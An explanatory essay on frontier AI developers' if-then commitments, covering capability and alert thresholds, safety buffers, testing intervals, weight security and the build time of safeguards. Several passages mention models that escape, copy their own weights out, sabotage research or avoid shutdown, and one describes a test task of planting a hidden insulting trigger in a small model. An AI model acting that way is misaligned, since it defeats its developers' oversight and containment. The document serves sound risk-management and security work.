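# Safety buffers and lead time in if-then commitments for frontier AI

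## What an if-then commitment is and how a capability test triggers it

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise that if a future model reaches a stated dangerous capability, the developer will have stated safeguards in place or will stop developing or releasing the model. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) began publishing these commitments in September 2023, under titles such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". The commitments concern very large-scale harm. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, had in mind thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without an AI model.

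For an if-then commitment to work, the developer has to find out that a model has the capability, or is close to it, while there is still time to act.

### One commitment from beginning to end

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through one example in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that could coach a novice through the work would make that expertise available to anyone who could use the model.

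The "if" describes a capability of the model. Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant experience. The condition holds if the model's advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

The "then" consists of two safeguards, because an attacker can get the advice in two ways. The first is to ask the model for it. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. The developer must therefore offer the model only in settings where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice. The second way is to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. An attacker who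 has the weights can train the refusals away, so the developer must keep the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them.

In Karnofsky's version, the developer also promises not to deploy the model, or even store it, until it can provide these safeguards. In practice this probably means pausing development once there are signs that a model is getting close to the capability. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which first set out this kind of commitment in general terms, sets a different restriction for each missing safeguard. If a developer cannot prevent misuse, it must keep the model from all users, including its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and build no further models with the capability until its security is good enough.

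### The case for making safeguards conditional

Strong safeguards cost money and delay useful products, and most models do not need them. Karnofsky's main argument for the conditional form is that it requires safeguards only for models whose capabilities call for them. People who expect the dangerous capability, and therefore the safeguards, next year can also sign the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive, because the latter expect to pay for little more than some tests.

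He adds the practical benefit that a company expecting the capability in a given number of years can work out how many people it must now assign to security and jailbreak resistance. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing the safeguards by the time it had models that needed them.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, used the term "tripwire capability" for a capability that warrants an if-then commitment, and proposed five criteria. The capability has to fit a plausible account of how harm would come about. The harm has to be very large: he looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The capability has to be one that might emerge fairly soon, and its description has to be concrete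 enough to guide the design of a demanding test. Finally, the risk has to be hard to reduce. If a quick, cheap measure would be enough, a developer can take it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, without making an elaborate commitment.

Under that last criterion, if-then commitments are meant for dangers whose safeguards are slow to build, so a developer that waits for clear proof of danger before starting work on the safeguards will usually finish them too late.

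Karnofsky listed six candidate capabilities: advising novices on weapons, helping a moderately resourced state develop far worse weapons, greatly increasing such a state's ability to conduct cyber operations, finding software vulnerabilities much faster, making mass persuasion much cheaper, and automating AI research itself. He thought the case for very high damage was weaker for the two cyber capabilities than for some of the others. He left out capabilities such as large-scale fraud, where banks could respond to early incidents before the losses grew too great.

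Karnofsky also acknowledged that voluntary commitments will not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and that a careful developer may fall behind a careless one. METR addressed the second problem with an escape clause that lets a developer continue scaling if rivals are creating unacceptable risk and the developer has exhausted other remedies, provided it openly admits that its own scaling is no longer safe. Karnofsky conceded that testers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely. This limits his argument that if-then commitments can bring together people who disagree about when the danger will arrive, because those people still have to agree on how far to trust the tests.

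### From METR's proposal to a common structure

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was called ARC Evals in 2023. It credited the AI researcher Paul Christiano with much of the proposal's intellectual content. Anthropic published the first company policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its page, and thanked ARC Evals for its advice. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Models at the time were at AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own, would be at ASL-3 and need stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy, though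 the company dropped the promise in that form in February 2026.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded risks from low to critical. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its grade with safeguards in place was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that grade was high or below. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework defined "critical capability levels" but at first let the company choose the safeguards for each level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

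Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment, and eleven describe security for model weights. Fewer contain the if-then elements. Nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing; Magic and xAI define thresholds but make no such commitment. California's Senate Bill 53 makes part of this structure law by requiring large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers thresholds and safeguards.

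The wording of the thresholds is a weak point. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from OpenAI's first framework that reasonable observers could interpret differently. If observers disagree about whether a model has met a threshold, the company that wrote the threshold gets to decide.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

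The ideal experiment for the weapons example is impossible to carry out. Researchers would have to recruit capable people with no relevant expertise, give one group the model and the other only search engines and textbooks, tell both to make and release a weapon, and count the successes.

Real tests approximate this, some more closely than others. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes laboratory trials with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that cannot spread between humans but is about as difficult to handle as the real one. These trials are expensive and slow. Researchers can also have a human expert play a future model over chat, see where novices need help, and turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. The most common tests in 2024 were simpler still and consisted of biology and chemistry questions that are much easier than building a weapon.

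A model that does badly on easy questions is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert, but one that does well may or may not be able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Karnofsky pointed out that easy tests lose their value as models improve. As a backstop, he proposed "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that a developer could in principle run. One such test would have the model guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the tripwire capability, but nobody would have a practical way left to show that. He wrote that the developer should then arguably act on the strong possibility that the model has the capability.

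The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Without it, a model with refusal training can fail a weapons test because it declines to answer. Anthropic included elicitation in its 2023 definition of ASL-3. A model qualified if it could reach the dangerous capability after further work costing less than 1 percent of its original training, since somebody who stole the weights could do that work too. Under OpenAI's later framework, any single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because prompting methods and tools keep improving after the test.

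Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, a family of models from 2024, produced mixed evidence. People with access to a version without safeguards answered harmful biology questions slightly more accurately, and faster, than people with only internet search. On a new multiple-choice test, Claude 3 Opus did better than the older Claude 2.1 but stayed below the trigger. On some experimental tests of biological design it did worse than the older model, which Anthropic took as a hint that its testers had not drawn out the model's full ability. It is impossible to tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the testers failed to draw out what it can do. A model can also score too high because it has memorised the answers to similar questions from its training data.

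### Why capability stands in for risk

The public cares about risk, the likelihood and severity of harm. Some industries regulate it directly. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argued that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to make decisions that way. Capabilities are easier to measure, and they are a major factor in the risk, because the knowledge chemists use to find medicines can also help a terrorist find a poison.

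Capability thresholds are an imperfect substitute for measuring risk, because the danger from a model also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. If suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their orders effectively, the risk would fall even though the model remained just as good at advising novices. A threshold that ignores such barriers can be too strict. Koessler and her colleagues recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds in day-to-day decisions.

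Computing power is further from risk than capability is, but a developer can measure it exactly and forecast it before training begins. The raw quantity misses improvements in method, so developers use effective compute, which converts better algorithms and more computing into one equivalent amount of training compute. Anthropic defined it in 2023 as roughly the compute that a model would have needed without any improvements in training techniques. In simplified form:

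effective compute = actual compute × gain in training efficiency

Suppose a developer trained its last model with 10²⁵ operations and trains the next one with 2 × 10²⁵, using methods that get the same performance from half the computation. The new model's effective compute is 2 × 10²⁵ × 2 = 4 × 10²⁵, four times that of the old one, though the actual computation only doubled. In practice, developers can't measure the efficiency gain directly, so Anthropic proposed inferring it from performance, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Effective compute tracks general progress, so a developer can use it to decide when to test, but not to determine whether a particular model can help with a weapon.

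### Two thresholds and two lengths of time

The capability threshold is the level at which a developer's existing safeguards would no longer be enough. In the weapons example, the novice has a real chance of success at that level. The alert threshold is a test result below that level, and reaching it triggers the commitment. Anthropic's term for it in 2023 was "warning signs", and Google DeepMind's was "early warning evaluations". The safety buffer is the distance between the two thresholds. Anthropic at first aimed for a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute.

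A buffer is useful because it gives the developer time. Lead time runs from the trigger to when a model would reach the capability threshold. Build time is how long the developer needs to put the required safeguards in place. The dates below are invented and assume that the developer starts work at the trigger and that progress stays steady.

| Date | Model capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
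| 1 January | A model passes the alert threshold | Work begins |
| 1 July | Still below the capability threshold | Ready, after a build time of six months |
| 1 September | A model reaches the capability threshold, after a lead time of eight months | In place for two months |

In this example, the developer never has to stop. If the safeguards took twelve months to build, they would be ready on the following 1 January, four months after a model had become dangerous. The developer would then have to halt for at least four months before the capability threshold, or cross it and have a dangerous model without adequate protection. It could shorten the wait by starting work on the safeguards before the alert. Anthropic did this in 2023, when it was already preparing its ASL-3 measures while its best model, Claude 2, was still at ASL-2.

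For some capabilities, nobody can estimate the build time. METR thought that a model able to automate AI research, or to cause human extinction, might require advances in the basic science of AI safety that would take a long and unpredictable time. No plausible lead time would cover that, and METR suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause in such a case.

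## Why the trigger must come before the dangerous level

A developer could set the trigger at the capability threshold itself. It would train models as usual, test them, and start work on stronger safeguards on the day a model turned out to be dangerous. The argument for triggering earlier has five premises:

- Developers test models at intervals, and good tests are slow.
- Models come in discrete sizes, so a new model can be much more capable than the last one.
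- Strong safeguards take a long time to build.
- A dangerous model can do harm before its developer releases it.
- Some of that harm is permanent.

If developers test at intervals and models improve in large steps, a developer that waits for proof of danger will usually get that proof after a model has crossed the threshold. The developer will then have a dangerous model without adequate protection until it has built the safeguards. This would be acceptable if the model could do no harm in the meantime, or only harm the developer could later undo.

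### How late a developer finds out

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it expected to have trouble stopping short of a threshold because serious tests usually require fine-tuning the model first, which takes time. The company planned to test whenever training had advanced by a set amount, and every three months to catch later improvements in prompts and tools. It wanted a buffer large enough for training to continue safely while the tests ran. Without one, a developer has to stop training for every round of tests or accept that the model may cross the threshold before the results come in.

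Designing the tests is also slow. In his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), speaking as METR's policy director, described METR's attempt to write AI research tasks that would take a skilled human eight hours. Models at the time already did about as well on these tasks as humans did in their first two hours. Painter warned that testers could spend months writing tasks this hard and soon see models master them.

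A developer can run quick tests as often as it likes. Anthropic suggested starting with a simple multiple-choice test and running thorough tests only on models that do well on it. But a high score on the simple test shows only that the model might be dangerous, so a developer that acts on that score is already using an early trigger.

A developer chooses a model's size before training it, and tests on the previous model can't show that the next one will be safe. But capability grows during a training run, so testing partway through narrows the gap between tests, which weakens the premise about discrete sizes. These mid-run tests are less reliable because a partly trained model has not yet had the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities, and Anthropic warned that performance may not rise in step with compute in the middle of a run. The company promised to fine-tune and test partly trained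 models anyway, and relied on the buffer to cover some of the error.

Setting a trigger early means assuming that a weaker model gives some warning of what a stronger one will do. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe this assumption behind Google DeepMind's safety work in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that general capabilities will not jump suddenly if compute and research effort increase gradually, but not that progress will be slow in calendar time. They find it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that developers have very little time to notice a problem and react.

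The tests must also be able to detect a model that is close to the threshold but still below it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within some margin of it. In Anthropic's 2023 tests for autonomy, for example, the danger was a model that could copy itself, acquire money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. The tests used simpler tasks, each of which a human specialist could finish in two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a program that would spread to almost undefended machines on a small test network. In another, it had to give a small language model a hidden tendency to insult anyone who asked for its birthday.

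A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected that some further work could easily raise such a success rate. Passing half of the tasks set off the trigger, a threshold Anthropic set low to create the buffer.

A margin also allows for abilities that the testers failed to bring out. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends conservative margins for this reason. Developers do not always explain how they allow for such abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework only 25 percent for its account of improvements made after training. The framework mentioned a safety buffer, but the reviewers had to guess that it was meant to cover those improvements.

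### Why delaying the release is not enough

A developer that finds out late that its model is dangerous can still keep it in-house until the safeguards are ready, so that no outside user has access to it without them. If this were sufficient, a late trigger would cost the developer some revenue but harm no one else, and there would be little reason to have a buffer.

The objection is correct for many safeguards, and Anthropic's 2023 policy was consistent with it. The company promised to have its ASL-3 deployment measures ready before using an ASL-3 model, not before training one. These measures included classifiers (smaller models that detect attempted misuse) and limiting access to vetted users where a useful capability could not be separated from a dangerous one. They also included red-teaming, in which leading experts try to get dangerous help from the model despite its safeguards. Anthropic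 expected red-teaming to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. The experts need the actual model with its safeguards working, so some delay will occur between training and release however early the warning comes.

The objection fails for harm that does not depend on release. Anthropic divided catastrophic risks into deployment risks, which come from using a model, and containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Its examples of containment risks were a thief stealing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping while the developer is using it internally.

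Possession risk begins during training, because the weights exist from the start of the run and become more valuable as it goes on. Anthropic therefore promised to have its ASL-3 security in place before it trained an ASL-3 model. For the same reason, it applied its ASL-3 standard to any model that was dangerous at any stage of training, including the stage after the main run but before the model had learned to refuse harmful requests, when a thief would have no refusals to remove.

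#### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, identified about 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and steal its weights. In most cases, vulnerability to just one can be enough to compromise the developer's security.

Using stolen weights is far cheaper than producing them. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) to run a model. Besides the weights, thieves need only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that thieves who have trained the model to stop refusing requests could also distribute the unrestricted version widely.

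Withholding a model from the public does little to prevent theft of its weights. RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and use on a customer's own premises. The first three begin before release.

Withholding the model still helps somewhat. RAND treats the need to keep models available online as a serious obstacle to isolating them, and a model with no customers can run on fewer machines. The developer could even take the finished model offline entirely. But the weights will have been on the training network for the whole run, and taking them offline does nothing about a copy that somebody has already made. The developer would also have to stop its own work with the model, which delays much more than a release.

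#### Dangerous use inside the company

Delaying release protects even less if the danger comes from the developer's own use of the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, argues that when a company is close to automating AI research entirely, a model's economic value comes increasingly from research inside the company and less from serving customers. The company could keep the model from the public for a year while using it heavily, and states would have as much reason to steal it as if it were on sale.

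The model itself might also be a threat. Thiergart and her colleagues count models that try to sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the company as a kind of insider threat, though their first draft contains no measures specific to such models.

In 2023, Anthropic considered a model escaping to be a danger mainly of later models. It thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to overcome even simple security measures or survive for long on its own, so the possession risk at that level was mostly theft. It classed misuse by its own staff as a deployment risk, which a developer can partly control by logging and monitoring how staff use the model, or by leaving the model unused.

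#### Harm that cannot be undone

If people misuse a model through the developer's own service, the developer can still block them, fix the weakness they exploited, or withdraw the model. Once a copy of the weights is on somebody else's computer, none of these measures affects it.

RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. There is less evidence of theft by outside attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although attackers had got into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. The evidence shows that developers cannot recover leaked weights. The claim that a thief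 would use them to cause a catastrophe is inferred from what a future model could do, and no past case confirms it.

A stolen model can remain dangerous after better models appear. When the interviewer in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* suggested that a stolen model might soon be obsolete, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, answered that it depends on what the attacker wants, and that a theft could still put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. In the weapons example, a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can still do so after a more capable model appears elsewhere.

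Some of what a developer has to protect exists before the dangerous model does. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Unlike weights, which sit in a single file, these insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can give one away in a short conversation. If they leak, others could build dangerous models more easily. A company that waits for a test result before protecting them may find that they have already leaked.

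### Which safeguards need notice

Whether a safeguard needs an early trigger depends on when the safeguard must be ready and what the developer must give up if it is late.

| Safeguard | When it has to be ready | What the developer must do if it is late |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, misuse classifiers, expert red-teaming | Before outsiders can use the model | Postpone the release |
| Logging and monitoring of internal use | Before staff or AI agents use the model | Leave the model unused |
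| Security of the weights against criminals and insiders | Before training produces a dangerous model | Stop training below the capability threshold |
| Security of the weights against states | Before training produces a model that states would make a priority to steal | Stop training earlier, possibly for years |

A developer can postpone a release after discovering that a model is dangerous, but it cannot wait until then to secure the weights, because they are already at risk. To avoid that risk, it has to stop training before the model reaches the dangerous level, which requires knowing that the level is near. A developer therefore needs an alert threshold even if it is willing to pause.

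Early notice is also useful when a developer could delay release until its safeguards are ready. If it starts building its classifiers at the alert, it can release the model sooner and save money, whereas the buffer for security protects the public.

### How long the safeguards take to build

RAND's estimates are the usual starting point for weight security. It defined five levels of security by the attackers that each can probably keep out:

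- Level 1 keeps out amateurs.
- Level 2 keeps out most professional hackers who attack opportunistically.
- Level 3 keeps out criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 keeps out most of the routine operations of the leading state-backed groups.
- Level 5 could plausibly keep out most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and the effort rises steeply. For example, RAND recommends two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4, and eight at level 5.

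Nevo and his colleagues thought that companies could complete most of the urgent measures within about a year if they prioritised them. These include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to them. They gave five years as an example of how long it might take to build defences against the most capable attackers (level 5), which RAND considered impossible in 2024. RAND advised companies that need to climb several levels within a few years to start the slow measures from the higher levels immediately, while completing the lower levels.

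The five-year figure is an illustration, and the 32 specialists RAND interviewed from government, the security industry and AI companies disagreed about what level 5 would require. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. If the pessimists are right, no lead time is long enough to build this safeguard, and a developer that makes it a condition of further training has in effect promised to stop.

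Painter mentioned the same disagreement over whether, and for how long, a company can keep a determined state out. He gave no estimate in years, but he described how security work could hold a company back. Some startups have reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the security requirements might mean halting the company's work and moving the entire team of 30 onto security. In Painter's experience, companies that make an if-then commitment hire more people for security, which supports Karnofsky's account of the practical benefit.

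He also expected that if the security came too late, developers would probably feel pressure to exceed their own limits, on the grounds that somebody else was already doing so. Faster progress on security would make this less likely.

#### One completed case

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that promised strong safeguards and later implemented them. It committed to its ASL-3 measures on 19 September 2023 and activated them about 20 months later, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

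This is only a rough guide to the build time. Anthropic had already begun some of the security work when it published the policy, so the full build may have taken longer. But the activation date depended partly on when a model appeared that seemed to need the measures, and some of them may have been ready well before then. In 2023 Anthropic expected the requirements to become relevant within a year or two and to take substantial effort and planning.

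The security part of ASL-3 was meant to make theft unlikely for attackers without a state's resources and expensive for states. That is close to RAND's level 3. Anthropic's experience and RAND's estimate for the urgent measures together suggest that a company that starts early and takes the work seriously needs one to two years to build security against criminals.

Anthropic expected the next level to take much longer. Its early sketch of ASL-4 security called for making the model prohibitively costly for states to steal, even if they had help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. Meeting that standard would probably require new security research and "multiple years of advance planning".

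#### Estimates from 2026

Statements from 2026 still put security against state attackers several years away. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 to work out how AI companies could reach RAND's security level 5, published the draft standard by Thiergart and her colleagues in March 2026. It aims to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft focuses on the parts that companies have to plan years ahead, and Thiergart and colleagues write that companies will not be able to add these quickly once the need becomes urgent.

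Buildings are one such part. The design calls for a network with no outside connections, in facilities modelled on those the American government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. The most sensitive systems would sit in shielded enclosures with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Another part is the AI chips, which would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the rest of the computer or had physical access to the chip. Chips on sale in early 2026 did not fully meet these requirements. New hardware security features take years to develop, so an AI company has to approach chip makers while they are still designing a chip.

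The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anybody can secure long-distance connections between data centres against a state. If nobody can, companies would have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concluded that companies could make some improvements relatively quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. An undated essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, similarly judged that the United States would still be years away from protecting its AI systems against hostile states even if its national security depended on it.

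This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates of several years come largely from one circle of experts, most of whom want companies to invest more in security. People who worked on the RAND report wrote the IFP essay. At least three security specialists, Jason Clinton of Anthropic and the former Google executives Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, appear in the acknowledgments of both the RAND report and the 2026 draft standard. Still, these experts are also the people who would have to do the work, and the slowest items, such as new buildings and new chips, take years in other industries too.

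The task force also aims for companies to be able to activate level 5 within six months of deciding to, once the slow preparations are complete. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible. If it is, the build time consists of several years of preparation followed by six months of activation.

An alert threshold can plausibly give a developer six months' notice. It is much less likely to give several years' notice, because models far below the dangerous level would have to trigger it. The developer therefore has to begin preparation that takes years based on a forecast. Shah and his colleagues describe this as Google DeepMind's approach, in which the company can estimate when a model will reach a capability threshold and prepare safeguards on a suitable timescale. They also prefer safeguards that developers can quickly add to their existing training methods, since powerful systems might arrive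 soon. That preference shortens the build time for refusal training and monitoring, but does little to shorten it for data centres.

### The cost of acting too early

Acting early wastes time and money if the dangerous capability comes late or not at all. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a test raised an alert before safeguards were in place, the company had to pause training while it worked out whether the test had been too cautious. Strict security also slows people down. The RAND specialists disagreed most about the measures that would do most harm to productivity and collaboration, and some insisted that a company limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. Painter's example suggests that a small company might have to give up all its other work. IFP proposes that governments and companies develop the tools for level 5 now and switch them on only if AI systems become important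 enough to need them. It argues that having this option would not in itself slow AI progress, but estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. IFP would first build small prototype facilities, which could also house a model whose developer discovered only after training that it needed such protection. Preparing in this way avoids most of the delay that an early trigger can cause, but the money for preparations is spent even if the trigger is never reached.

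## How the time between tests sets the size of the buffer

Because acting early is burdensome, a developer wants the smallest buffer that will still warn it in time. Anthropic's September 2023 policy contains the most fully specified attempt to work out that size. The company promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that its tests would set off the trigger while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

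### The worst case between two tests

Suppose the alert threshold is at 100 on a scale of effective compute, and a 6x buffer puts the capability threshold at 600. In the worst case, the developer tests a model at 99, just under the alert threshold, finds nothing alarming, and continues training. The next test is due when effective compute has grown fourfold, to 396. The developer learns only then that the model is far past the alert threshold, and effective compute can grow by only another factor of about 1.5 before it reaches the capability threshold.

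Anthropic meant this remainder to cover the training that continues while the tests run. With a buffer of exactly 4x, the second round of tests would begin just as the model reached the dangerous level.

If the developer happens to test a model at 101, the trigger fires with almost the whole 6x still ahead. But the lead time depends on where the model is when a test falls due, so the developer can count on only the last 1.5x.

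### How long the buffer lasts

Security staff and builders work in months, so the developer has to convert these multiples into time. Anthropic supplied the figure for this a year later, for another purpose. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which replaced the first version in October of that year, the company estimated that the effective compute of the most capable models had grown by about 35x a year from 2018 to early 2024. It multiplied three yearly rates:

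- 4.2x from using more computing power
- 2.8x from more efficient algorithms
- 3x from improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools

The first two rates come from published research. The third is an informal estimate.

Anthropic needed the figure to define its capability threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross the threshold if it fully automated the work of a junior researcher, or if it sped up progress so that one year brought as much as two had before. Over two average years, effective compute grows by a factor of 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

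The table shows how long the 2023 buffer would last at these rates. Anthropic did not publish these conversions, but they follow from its figures if growth is steady. The first row leaves out improvements made after training, which are the hardest to measure.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow 4x | Time to grow 6x | Time to grow the last 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12x | 6.7 months | 8.7 months | 60 days |
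| 35x | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 42 days |
| 1,000x | 2.4 months | 3.1 months | 21 days |

At the average rate, the developer has between about six weeks, in the worst case, and six months, in the best case, from the start of the tests to the dangerous level.

Six weeks is probably enough for the tests. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic wanted to finish testing and decide what to do within about a month of a model becoming due for tests. Some tests are much quicker than others. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that automated tests were fairly easy to run, while tests that needed people to work with the model could be much more expensive. When Anthropic first ran the full procedure, on Claude 3, its staff also had to create many of the tests. They had to plan the training run around the tests because they did not want to stop it just because they were unprepared.

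At a growth rate of 1,000x a year, three weeks would be too short for a month of tests. Anthropic treated that rate as a sign that a model greatly accelerates AI research, so the 6x buffer would become too small at about the time such a model appeared.

Joseph also said that a gap of one week of training between the tests and the real danger would be "really scary." At 35x a year, average progress over a week is a factor of only 1.07. By that measure, Anthropic's worst case was about six times better than the one-week gap.

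#### Progress that comes in bursts

Uneven growth in effective compute affects which of Anthropic's two schedules requires a test first. At 35x a year, effective compute grows by only 2.4x in three months, so on average the quarterly test would come before the one required after 4x growth. Effective compute would then have to grow another 2.5x to reach the dangerous level, which would take another three months.

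The 4x rule matters when progress comes in a burst, especially while a developer is training a much larger model than its last one. On a fixed number of chips, a training run adds computation at a constant rate. If a run takes 60 days to reach four times the effective compute of the last model tested, it will reach six times after 90 days, leaving 30 days for the tests. With twice as many chips, the run would reach 4x in 30 days and leave only 15 days for the tests. A given buffer therefore provides less time when a company can train faster, even if the industry as a whole is progressing at its usual speed.

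### A formula for the size of the buffer

Anthropic published no general rule for the size of a buffer. The following formula is a reconstruction from the parts of its 2023 policy:

buffer ≥ interval × G^(test time + build time) × error allowance

G is the yearly growth in effective compute, and both times are in years. The interval covers growth before the developer tests again, and the second factor covers growth while it runs the tests and builds the safeguards. Build time counts only if the developer continues training while it builds, because a model no longer in training uses up little of the buffer. The error allowance is the factor by which the tests might make a model look further from the dangerous level than it is. It equals 1 if the tests are perfect.

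Take an interval of 4x, growth of 35x a year, one month of tests, and a developer that stops training if the tests raise an alarm:

4 × 35^(1/12) = 4 × 1.34 ≈ 5.4

Anthropic's 6x buffer was therefore large enough, with a factor of about 1.1 left over for error. With growth of 1,000x a year, Anthropic would have needed a buffer of 7.1x by the same calculation, so 6x would have been too small even with perfect tests.

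#### How much error the buffer could absorb

A factor of 1.1 leaves little room for error. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after training amount to a factor of 3 a year, so 1.1 covers about five weeks of them. If the testers' prompts and tools were five weeks behind the best that a thief might use, that gap would use up the whole allowance. A developer can keep more of the 1.5x to cover error by finishing the tests faster or by pausing while they run.

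Developers also cannot easily tell whether a test triggers at one-sixth of the dangerous level. A test measures how many tasks a model can do, but the buffer is a multiple of effective compute. To connect the two, a developer must know how test scores rise with effective compute and what a dangerous model would score, though nobody has built one yet. Anthropic gave no evidence that a model passing half of its autonomy tasks would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

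Anthropic planned for the possibility that a test would prove too cautious. If a model set off the trigger but further analysis showed that more than 6x remained, the company would write new tests and amend the policy before it resumed training. Joseph gave the same account and added that the change would have to go to the board.

Another objection is that the region between the two thresholds may be narrower than developers suppose. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the policy, defended the general approach in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). One commenter replied that such policies assume a substantial period in which models trigger the tests but do not yet threaten human survival. Another pointed out that testers' methods for drawing out dangerous abilities would need to be as good as any invented later. Hubinger agreed that missed capabilities were a serious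 concern, but thought developers could solve the problem for capability tests. The formula takes both critics' points as inputs and cannot settle them. It gives the right buffer size only if capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute and someone can estimate the error.

### Why 6x does not pay for the safeguards

The buffer has to be far larger if the developer wants to continue training while it builds the safeguards. The next table applies the formula with an interval of 4x, one month of tests and no allowance for error.

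| Build time after the tests | Buffer at 35x a year | Buffer at 1,000x a year |
|---|---|---|
| None, because training stops | 5.4x | 7.1x |
| 6 months | 32x | 225x |
| 12 months | 190x | 7,100x |
| 20 months | 2,000x | 710,000x |

RAND thought companies would need about twelve months for the most urgent security measures. Anthropic took roughly twenty months to go from promising its ASL-3 safeguards to activating them. The SL5 Task Force hopes that well-prepared companies could switch on their strongest security in six months, but even that lead time would require a buffer five times as large as Anthropic's.

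With progress of 35x a year, the interval between tests lasts 4.7 months, the tests take one month and the building takes twelve months, for a total of 17.7 months. A buffer of 190x is the progress made in that time. The developer would have to design a test that reliably triggers on models almost 18 months behind the dangerous one.

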